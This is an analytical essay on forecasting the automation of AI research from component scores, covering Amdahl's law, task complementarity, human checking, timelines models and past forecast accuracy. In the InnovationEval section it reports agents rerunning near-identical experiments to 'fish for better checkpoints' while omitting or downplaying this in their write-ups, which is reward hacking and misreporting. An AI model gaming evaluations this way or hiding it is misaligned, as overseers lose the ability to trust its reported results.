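A score measures a model and its scaffold together, so moving a model into a better workflow can raise its end-to-end success while its component scores stay the same. The integration ratio I would then rise from, say, 0.5 to 0.9, although the model hadn't changed. Anyone who can use the workflow benefits from that gain, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well on a project for which nobody has written a workflow.

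A fair test would run every model in every scaffold. Changing one of them at a time from a single starting point isn't enough, because the value of a workflow can depend on the model. Here is an invented example:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 40 | 60 |
| Workflow | 50 | 55 |

The workflow adds ten points to the older model's score and takes five from the newer one's. Someone who compared only the older model in the simple loop with the newer model in the workflow would see a 15-point gain but couldn't tell how much came from the model and how much from the workflow. *MARS* compared Kaggle agents in this two-by-two layout, but nobody seems to have done the same for complete research projects with enough runs to measure the interaction between model and workflow.

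All the combinations should have the same tools, computing budget and projects. The designers should finish their workflows before anyone chooses the projects, and the graders shouldn't know which system produced each result. Researchers could then remove the fixed order, handover formats, checks and stopping rule one at a time to see which matter. Some projects should be ones where the original plan turns out to be wrong.

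### When the project departs from the plan

Suppose the duplicate-review agent finds, halfway through its runs, that most of the near-copies are reviews of kitchen appliances. Removing them also changes the mix of products, which could by itself affect accuracy in another shop. The agent needs a new control that keeps the mix constant. AutoResearchClaw's workflow would let it revise the experiment or return to the hypotheses, but the agent would first have to realise that the finding matters. People who write a workflow can let the agent return to an earlier step, but they can't list every reason for doing so.

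One of AutoResearchClaw's own projects was supposed to compare ways of testing a model on small samples, but all eight methods gave identical results, with zero bias. The system still wrote a complete paper. Its check on the numbers found nothing wrong because the zeros were real measurements from the logs. The required pilot run was meant to catch identical results, but it evidently didn't prevent this.

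An agent can also lose points for departing from a plan when it is right to do so. One of Qiushi Engine's projects wrongly described a tool called FactCC as extracting facts from text, when it actually judges whether a sentence is consistent with a document. The agent noticed the mistake and built a module that worked like the real tool, but the judge marked the requirement as unmet, probably because the module didn't match the description. A score that rewards following the specification can therefore understate the value of an agent that questions it.

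In the project with identical results, human guidance solved the problem by having the system check whether the methods produced different outcomes. The new run gave results that the paper could compare. Liu and colleagues tested such guidance on ten topics, counting a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Human guidance | Topics with an acceptable paper |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
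| Before the experiments only | 3 of 10 |
| After the experiments only | 3 of 10 |
| Both | 7 of 10 |

If the benefits of early and late guidance were additive, providing both would have led to about four acceptable papers. Early guidance made the experiments feasible, and late guidance kept the claims to what the evidence supported, so each may have helped much more when combined with the other. With only ten topics, though, chance could account for much of the difference. More human involvement didn't always help. When a person had to approve all 23 stages, only five topics led to an acceptable paper.

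## What partial automation does to research output

When people and AI share the work, the agent's usefulness depends on how much more research the people can complete with its help, even if it can't finish a project alone. Suppose a researcher needs ten weeks for a project like the duplicate-review study. Eight of those weeks go on reading, coding and drafting, which AI can speed up. The other two go on choosing the question and the controls, and on deciding what the results show.

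### Amdahl's law

If AI does its part ten times as fast, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 weeks. The researcher can then finish about 3.6 times as many projects a year. Even if AI did its part instantly, each project would still take two weeks, so output could be at most five times as high.

In general, let f be the share of the time that speeds up and s the speed-up. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so output is multiplied by

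$$G = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. As s grows, G approaches 1/(1 − f). After the tenfold speed-up, the researcher's own two weeks make up 71% of the project. Halving that time would raise output to 5.6 times the original level, which is more than the researcher would gain if the AI did its share instantly.

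The law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the AI can work on the next project while the researcher finishes the current one, the slower of the two determines the rate of output. A fourfold speed-up then cuts the AI's part to two weeks, which is already enough for five times the output.

It also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, and that nobody uses the saved time to do the remaining steps better. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers and reported in December 2025 that they used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. If the mix of work were fixed, that gain would require the 60% to be done 2.25 times as fast. But the staff reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more, so they seem to have put much of the saved time back into the same tasks.

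### Moving the saved time to other tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (January 2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as in O-ring production. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest.

In this invented example, a researcher has 30 hours to divide among planning, coding and writing. A task's quality is 0.50 if the researcher spends 10 hours on it, 0.70 with 15 hours, and 0.90 with all 30. A machine can do the coding or the writing with a quality of 0.40, which is worse than the researcher manages in 10 hours. The middle column of the table gives the product of the three qualities.

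| Tasks given to the machine | Output if 15 hours gives 0.70 | Output if 15 hours gives 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Coding | 0.196 | 0.121 |
| Coding and writing | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Handing over the coding raises output by 57% because the planning and writing improve by more than the code gets worse. Handing over the writing would raise output by 0.071 if the researcher were still doing the coding, but lowers it by 0.052 once the machine does the coding. The researcher therefore can't use separate scores for the machine's coding and writing to decide which tasks to hand over.

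In the last column, a task needs a long stretch of attention before the result gets much better. In this case, automating only one of the two tasks lowers output slightly, but automating both raises it. Gans and Goldfarb find that tasks may need to be automated together like this even when the machines improve smoothly.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because better machines make the remaining tasks more valuable. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the exposure of its separate tasks. They conclude that when the tasks are complements, such measures overstate how many workers AI will displace.

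All of this depends on the extra hours being useful, and more time may not improve a plan if the researcher can't see what is missing from it.

### One check for several steps

People also spend time checking what the AI produces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that a person can do by hand or delegate to AI. Consecutive AI steps form a chain, in which each step's output goes straight into the next and a person checks only the final result. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question. AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts a report, which the data scientist checks and presents.

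Adding a step to a chain makes the AI less likely to get the final result right but doesn't add another check, so the best arrangement may give the AI a step that a person does better.

Suppose a researcher can clean a data set by hand in 15 minutes. AI cleans it correctly 90% of the time, and each check takes the researcher 20 minutes. If the AI repeats the work until it passes, checking takes an average of 20/0.9, or about 22 minutes, so this step considered alone is faster to do by hand. The next step is an analysis, which AI also gets right 90% of the time. Each check of the analysis takes an hour, so checking takes about 67 minutes on average with repeats.

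Cleaning by hand and delegating the analysis takes 82 minutes. If AI does both steps and the researcher checks only the analysis, the chain succeeds 81% of the time and takes 60/0.81, or 74 minutes, so the researcher should delegate the cleaning after all.

If the AI succeeded at cleaning less than about 82% of the time, doing the cleaning by hand would be better again. An improvement in one component skill therefore changes who does the step only if it crosses a threshold like this one, however large or small it is. Demirer and colleagues expect sudden changes of this kind as AI improves, with longer chains and new job designs becoming worthwhile at particular thresholds.

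The calculation assumes that the final check catches every mistake in the chain, which is a strong assumption for research. Suppose the check misses a quarter of wrong results, and the researcher makes no mistakes in cleaning. About 2.7% of accepted analyses are then wrong if the researcher does the cleaning, compared with 5.5% if the AI does it. If test data leaks during cleaning, the final report may show no sign of it.

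Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on a database of occupational tasks combined with records of AI use. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. Occupations whose AI-suitable steps were scattered through the workflow used AI for fewer of their steps. A step was also more likely to go to AI in occupations where the neighbouring steps did. However, a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and the data cover occupations in general rather than research alone.

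*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives some evidence of how often people step in when they use AI for research. It analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. Chains of automated steps may therefore stay short in the parts of research that need the most judgement.

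### Weak links in economic growth

Jones and Tonetti model the effect of partial automation on a whole economy. People and machines can replace each other within a task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Producing new ideas is also a set of tasks, and machines gradually take over some of them. Even if some tasks are in unlimited supply, the remaining tasks limit output.

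For example, suppose software accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and becomes infinitely productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, output in this kind of model rises by only about 2% if all other resources stay where they are, and by about 4% if the people and equipment that produced software can move to other work. The same arithmetic gives a much larger gain for research if AI takes over most of the work, as in the ten-week project.

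Jones and Tonetti set the model's parameters from US data. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private sector would have had essentially no productivity growth from then until 2023, even with the machines already in use improving at their historical rates. They forecast that automation will speed up growth slowly, with output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

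They also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep a few. Growth becomes explosive in the first and eventually slows in the second, but output per person looks very similar in both for the next 75 years.

The forecast of slow acceleration depends on the low elasticity and on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did at different dates. They call this the weak link in their results and warn that the numbers will change. The calibration also relies on decades in which machines took over tasks fairly gradually, so if AI takes over research tasks much faster, the forecast will be too low even if the model is right about weak links.

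### What working scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. If the work of a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, a scientist can do about 1.21 times as much in the same time.

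Checking AI output uses up some of this gain. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the seven hours, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking can do about 1.15 times as much work as without AI.

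About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. The weakest-link rule would predict this. If AI increases a laboratory's ideas from four to eight a month but the laboratory can test only four, the backlog grows by four a month and the number of tested ideas stays the same.

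These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the online panels used for recruitment may have included too many frequent AI users. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, as Codreanu says in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the extra ideas may be worth less than the earlier ones.

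A randomised trial gives better evidence about cause and effect. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but submitted or posted no more papers.

Six months is a short time in which to complete a social science paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the bottleneck lies between starting a project and finishing it. It also changed people's habits only moderately. For example, 42% of the scientists with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The average effect across everyone could therefore be small even if the effect on the few who used AI only because of the trial was sizeable.

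The limits on speedup also vary by field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of that work, reports that data gathering takes up 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of the sessions. If AI couldn't speed up data gathering at all, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 3.5 times. The true limit is probably higher because some data gathering is purely digital.

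The same summary describes scenarios for statistics and computer science, where little of the work is physical. In these scenarios, research output roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises to as much as 15 or 16 times its original level if AI automates every step that isn't physical. Under Amdahl's law, a limit of 15 would mean that physical steps take about 7% of the time. Anthropic's researchers say these numbers follow from their assumptions and don't present them as forecasts.

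### How easily research inputs can replace one another

These models could be too pessimistic if strength in one part of research can offset a shortage in another. Suppose half of the laboratory's ideas are good. With four ideas and four tests a month, it tests two good ones on average. With eight ideas and a reliable way to rank them, it can test four good ones, which doubles its useful output without new equipment.

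Choosing better experiments can also replace some computing, as it did when Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human experts. But the model's small lead in final results suggests that better choices can improve results only to a limited extent when the amount of computing is fixed.

Substitution may also be easier across a field than within a project. Demirer and colleagues assume that every firm needs all of its steps in fixed proportions, but show that the economy can still behave as if its inputs were partly interchangeable, because firms differ in how they use AI. Similarly, a field could move towards questions that simulations can answer, even if no existing laboratory project could do without its experiments.

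The constant-elasticity function shows how much this matters. If a researcher always divides time in the best way, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the automated work and the rest, output is multiplied by

$$G = \left[(1-f) + f\,s^{\,\sigma-1}\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches $s^f$. The table applies the formula to the ten-week project, with f = 0.8.

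| Elasticity σ | Output with a tenfold speed-up | Output with an unlimited speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 4.0 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4.9 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | no limit |
| 2 | 8.2 times | no limit |

For a tenfold speed-up, varying the elasticity across its whole range changes output by a factor of about 2.3. The share of work that AI can speed up matters nearly as much. If it were 60% instead of 80%, Amdahl's law would give 2.2 times the output instead of 3.6. The elasticity matters much more for very large speed-ups, where even raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 more than triples the limit on output.

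Jones and Tonetti cite Young's (2025) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5. This estimate isn't specific to research, and it doesn't measure the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that the two elasticities differ when firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks. Forecasting AI research requires the elasticity between research labour, whether human or AI, and the computing used for experiments, and using Young's figure for it would be little better than guessing.

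The effect on research output also depends on how much time people have to adjust. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the economy, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks makes the tasks that AI can't do a stronger bottleneck, but less so if workers can move into those tasks quickly. A laboratory may not be able to retrain its programmers as experimenters within a month, but it can hire different people over several years.

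Even a good estimate of how easily research labour can replace computing, based on AI companies' past spending, might not apply if research labour became almost free. Companies have only tried certain mixes of researchers and computing, and substitution could become harder outside that range. An agent that chooses experiments well may halve the computing needed, but it still has to run some experiments.

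## Forecasting full automation of research from component gains

Full automation requires AI to do even the tasks that partial automation leaves to people because the AI does them badly. A forecaster who expects component scores to keep rising therefore has to estimate when end-to-end success will follow. Under the multiplicative rule, end-to-end success can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

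### Slow gains in the parts, fast gains in the whole

Suppose a project has twelve essential components with equal pass rates and independent failures.

| Pass rate of each component | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 89% |

Raising the components' shared pass rate, p, from 0.70 to 0.80 adds between five and six points to end-to-end success. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 21 points, and the four-point gain from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 35. Each extra point in p adds about 12p¹¹ points, which is a quarter of a point at 0.70 and nearly seven points at 0.95.

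The rise in the share of projects an agent completes also depends on how the components improve. If their failure rate starts at 30% and halves every year, the agent completes 1% of projects at first, then 14%, 39%, 63% and 80% over the next four years. This growth is fast, but there is no sudden jump in any single year.

Now suppose that eleven components are at 0.95 and one is at 0.30.

| Change to the agent | Average score | Projects completed |
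|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 17% |
| Eleven strong components raised to 0.99 | 0.93 | 27% |
| Weak component raised to 0.60 | 0.92 | 34% |
| Weak component raised to 0.95 | 0.95 | 54% |

A forecaster who reads the average of 0.90 as a success rate will think that full automation is close, even though the agent fails five out of six projects. The same forecaster will expect too little from the next improvement, because fixing the weak component raises the average by only five points but triples the number of completed projects. Averages can therefore make a forecast too early if it is based on the current level, or too late if it is based on the next change.

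The forecast depends most on how fast the weak component improves. If every component's failure rate halves each year, this agent's end-to-end success rate rises from 17% to 49% in one year and 72% in two. If the weak component stays at 0.30 while the other eleven improve at the same rate, the agent reaches 23% and then 26%, and can never exceed 30%.

### OpenAI's scores for research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research and where their performance is still uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving (the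 software that runs a finished model for its users).

If a project needed one task of each kind, these two rates would allow a joint success rate anywhere from 4% to 25%, so it could not equal their average, 52%. If failures were independent, the joint rate would be 20%.

OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
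| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so the October figure for the longer tasks would be about 21%. The actual figure of 35% suggests that the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, or that researchers delegate only the long tasks that look suitable.

The second possibility also affects the trend. The data include only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. Some of the improvement could come from better delegation, but if researchers began delegating more ambitious tasks, the trend would understate real progress. Either way, the 46% doesn't estimate the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could do.

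None of these scores measures research judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If research judgement is one of the components, multiplying the published scores leaves out what may be the lowest factor.

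### InnovationEval's end-to-end test

The research institute Epoch AI has tested agents on a whole research project, starting with finding the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe early results from its InnovationEval, published in October. An agent has to invent a method that beats a strong baseline for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from its main body of text. The agent proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the results, and repeats this until it succeeds or gives up.

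Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with those of a recent human-written paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper in training and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from rerunning nearly identical experiments and benefiting from chance. Comparing the methods after similar training times, and counting only the legitimate part of Sol's, reduced the figure to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It also used repeated runs to get a better score, and described them in its reasoning as "purely to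 fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which amounts to oracle substitution for the idea, but it still fell short of the paper's result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but it didn't match the paper's result either. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments.

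This suggests that finding ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. A forecaster who assumed that only finding ideas was a weakness would expect too much from an agent that got better at it.

The main limitation is that this result comes from a single paper, so 15% could be unusually high or low. A published success is also a demanding comparison, because teams whose ideas fail usually don't publish such a paper. A typical human team with the same brief and budget might not match SDPO. The 15% is a share of a performance gain, not a success probability, so it can't be compared directly with a product of pass rates. By the strict standard of matching the paper, the success rate in this small test was zero.

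Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. They plan to expand the test and repeat it.

### From components to a date

Most published forecasts of research automation extrapolate a measure of AI ability, or of the share of work that AI can do, and then use an economic model to estimate how much research would speed up. Few forecasts multiply pass rates.

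One of the simplest models is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). Its main quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. As AI software becomes more efficient, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model assumes that automated tasks take almost no time, that people do the remaining tasks, and that no task can substitute for another. Research labour therefore becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, as in Amdahl's law. The model then combines labour with computing power in a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each to a fixed power and multiplies the results.

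The model therefore combines tasks by a weakest-link rule, in which people can move their time to the tasks that are left, and combines labour and computing by a multiplicative rule. Research labour is ten times as productive at f = 0.90, fifty times at 0.98 and a hundred times at 0.99, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles its productivity. If the exponent on labour were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research ten times as fast with the same computing.

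But f treats each task as either automated or not, so a task that an agent does correctly 90% of the time must be counted as one or the other. The model also has no separate term for errors that spread between tasks. A forecaster who counts too many unreliable tasks as automated will predict full automation too early. METR says the model took about 15 hours of work, and its author expects that some of the assumptions could change.

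The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, is more detailed. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The model first estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then uses the constant-elasticity function to combine coding labour with the computing available for experiments. Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, is a multiplier equal to 1 for a median human researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile.

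The median estimate for the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and computing is about 0.87, which is close to the multiplicative rule. If the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited coding labour could raise the number of experiments up to 87-fold with the same computing, compared with twofold at an elasticity of 0.5. Much of the disagreement about computing bottlenecks is therefore about the value of this elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

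The first step, from coding scores to an Automated Coder, also relies heavily on judgement. The model originally extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a length the forecasters thought would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

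By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were calling this method's weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it is unclear what horizon would be enough or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly the part of this speed-up above 1 doubles, so growth from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling and growth from 2 to 3 as another. This approach starts from an effect on real work and needs fewer assumptions about how separate skills combine, but the speed-up is hard to measure.

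### The November forecast for 2027

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the best human researchers with no AI. Because it compares whole teams, AI could reach it while still being worse than people at some parts of research, if it were strong enough at others.

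The forecast draws on several methods, which treat components differently.

| What the method extrapolates | Predicted date | Implied combination rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Weakest link, with taste as the last skill needed |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Additive |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | None, since the estimate already covers the combined effect |
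| The full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that fit recent data | February 2027 | Constant elasticity, with taste as a multiplier |

The four forecasts give similar dates, but their methods share some assumptions and much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. The additive method, like any average, can hide weak components. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. Even if the share reached 95%, the remaining tasks could still determine how fast the research goes.

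METR's November assessment of Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR measured improvement on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times Anthropic's historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, The Rundown AI reports. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

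That is a good reason for them to revise the model, but it is weaker evidence for a particular date, since METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to research with less clear goals, where the rejected papers and InnovationEval suggest that agents are weakest.

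The gap that Naam found between benchmark forecasts and real work also seems to be growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecast. Naam's ratios imply that this length was only about 12 minutes, although the agents completed nearly half of delegated tasks lasting two to four hours. For a long project in which every step must work, the task length that agents complete 80% of the time matters more than the length they complete half the time. Naam's comparison has little data from Anthropic, so it can't rule out that Anthropic's agents are much further ahead.

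### Todd's scoring of past forecasts

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

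| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

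Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most but still far too low. One mistake Todd identifies is not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the multiplicative rule, they are exactly equivalent. With twelve equal components, doubling end-to-end success takes a 6% relative improvement in each one, whether the starting point is 2% or 10%. A forecaster who expected the same percentage-point gain each year would underestimate progress for as long as the doubling continued.

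Other forecasts did better. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%.

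Todd's results are strong evidence against one bottleneck argument, that a skill will stay weak because it is weak now. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. In the twelve-component example, improving a weak component by that much would take the agent from 23% to 53% with no other change.

They are much weaker evidence against the claim that a weak component limits the whole until it improves. Two of the four measures in the table are benchmark scores on separate skills, the time horizon mostly covers self-contained software tasks, and revenue shows that customers find AI useful, which can happen long before it completes projects alone. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. A bottleneck would explain fast benchmark gains with little change in the wider economy, but so would slow adoption, and this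 evidence doesn't clearly distinguish between them.

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the view that new ideas will remain a bottleneck. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights, but in mathematics AI progressed quickly from one to the other. This is a reason not to assume that new ideas will remain the bottleneck in other fields. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so research with slow or ambiguous feedback may not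 follow the same path.

### A procedure for forecasting

A forecaster can use component scores without trusting any one combination rule, by predicting the end-to-end result and then checking it.

1. **List the components.** Start from finished projects and write down everything that had to go right, including the choice of question and controls. Mark which components are essential. If nobody has scored one of them, give it a wide range instead of leaving it out.
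2. **Measure the weakest ones carefully.** Use the same model and scaffold throughout, count strict successes, and record how each failure rate changes over time. The strong components also need large samples once they approach 1. If all twelve have a measured rate of 0.95 but the true rate is two points lower or higher, the predicted end-to-end rate changes from 54% to 42% or 69%.
3. **Test dependence.** Record which components fail in each run. With twelve components at 0.95, the pass rates alone allow anything from 40% to 95% end to end, so without these records the forecast should cover that whole range.
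4. **Run whole projects.** Use new questions and let the agent work from its own outputs, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers in what they call shadow evaluations.
5. **Track the residual.** Recalculate the integration ratio, observed success over predicted success, with each new generation of models.

Suppose component scores predict that an agent will complete 7% of projects in March, and it completes 5%. In October they predict 28%, and it completes 10%. The ratio of actual to predicted completion has fallen from 0.71 to 0.36, so end-to-end performance is improving more slowly than the component scores predict. The forecaster should look for a component missing from the list, or for stages that the agent does worse in a full run. If the ratio had stayed the same, the agent would have completed 20% in October, and the forecaster could reasonably apply that ratio to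 the next prediction. A rising ratio could mean that the agent repairs more of its mistakes or that its failures overlap more.

Forty projects are too few to tell a 10% success rate from 20%. That takes about a hundred, even if the forecaster knows the 20% exactly. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 per project for model use, so a hundred projects would cost up to $300,000, plus GPU time. The median OpenAI researcher uses agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, so 125 such researchers use $300,000 worth in a day. Finding a hundred unpublished papers whose authors are willing to grade an agent's attempt is probably harder than paying for the projects.
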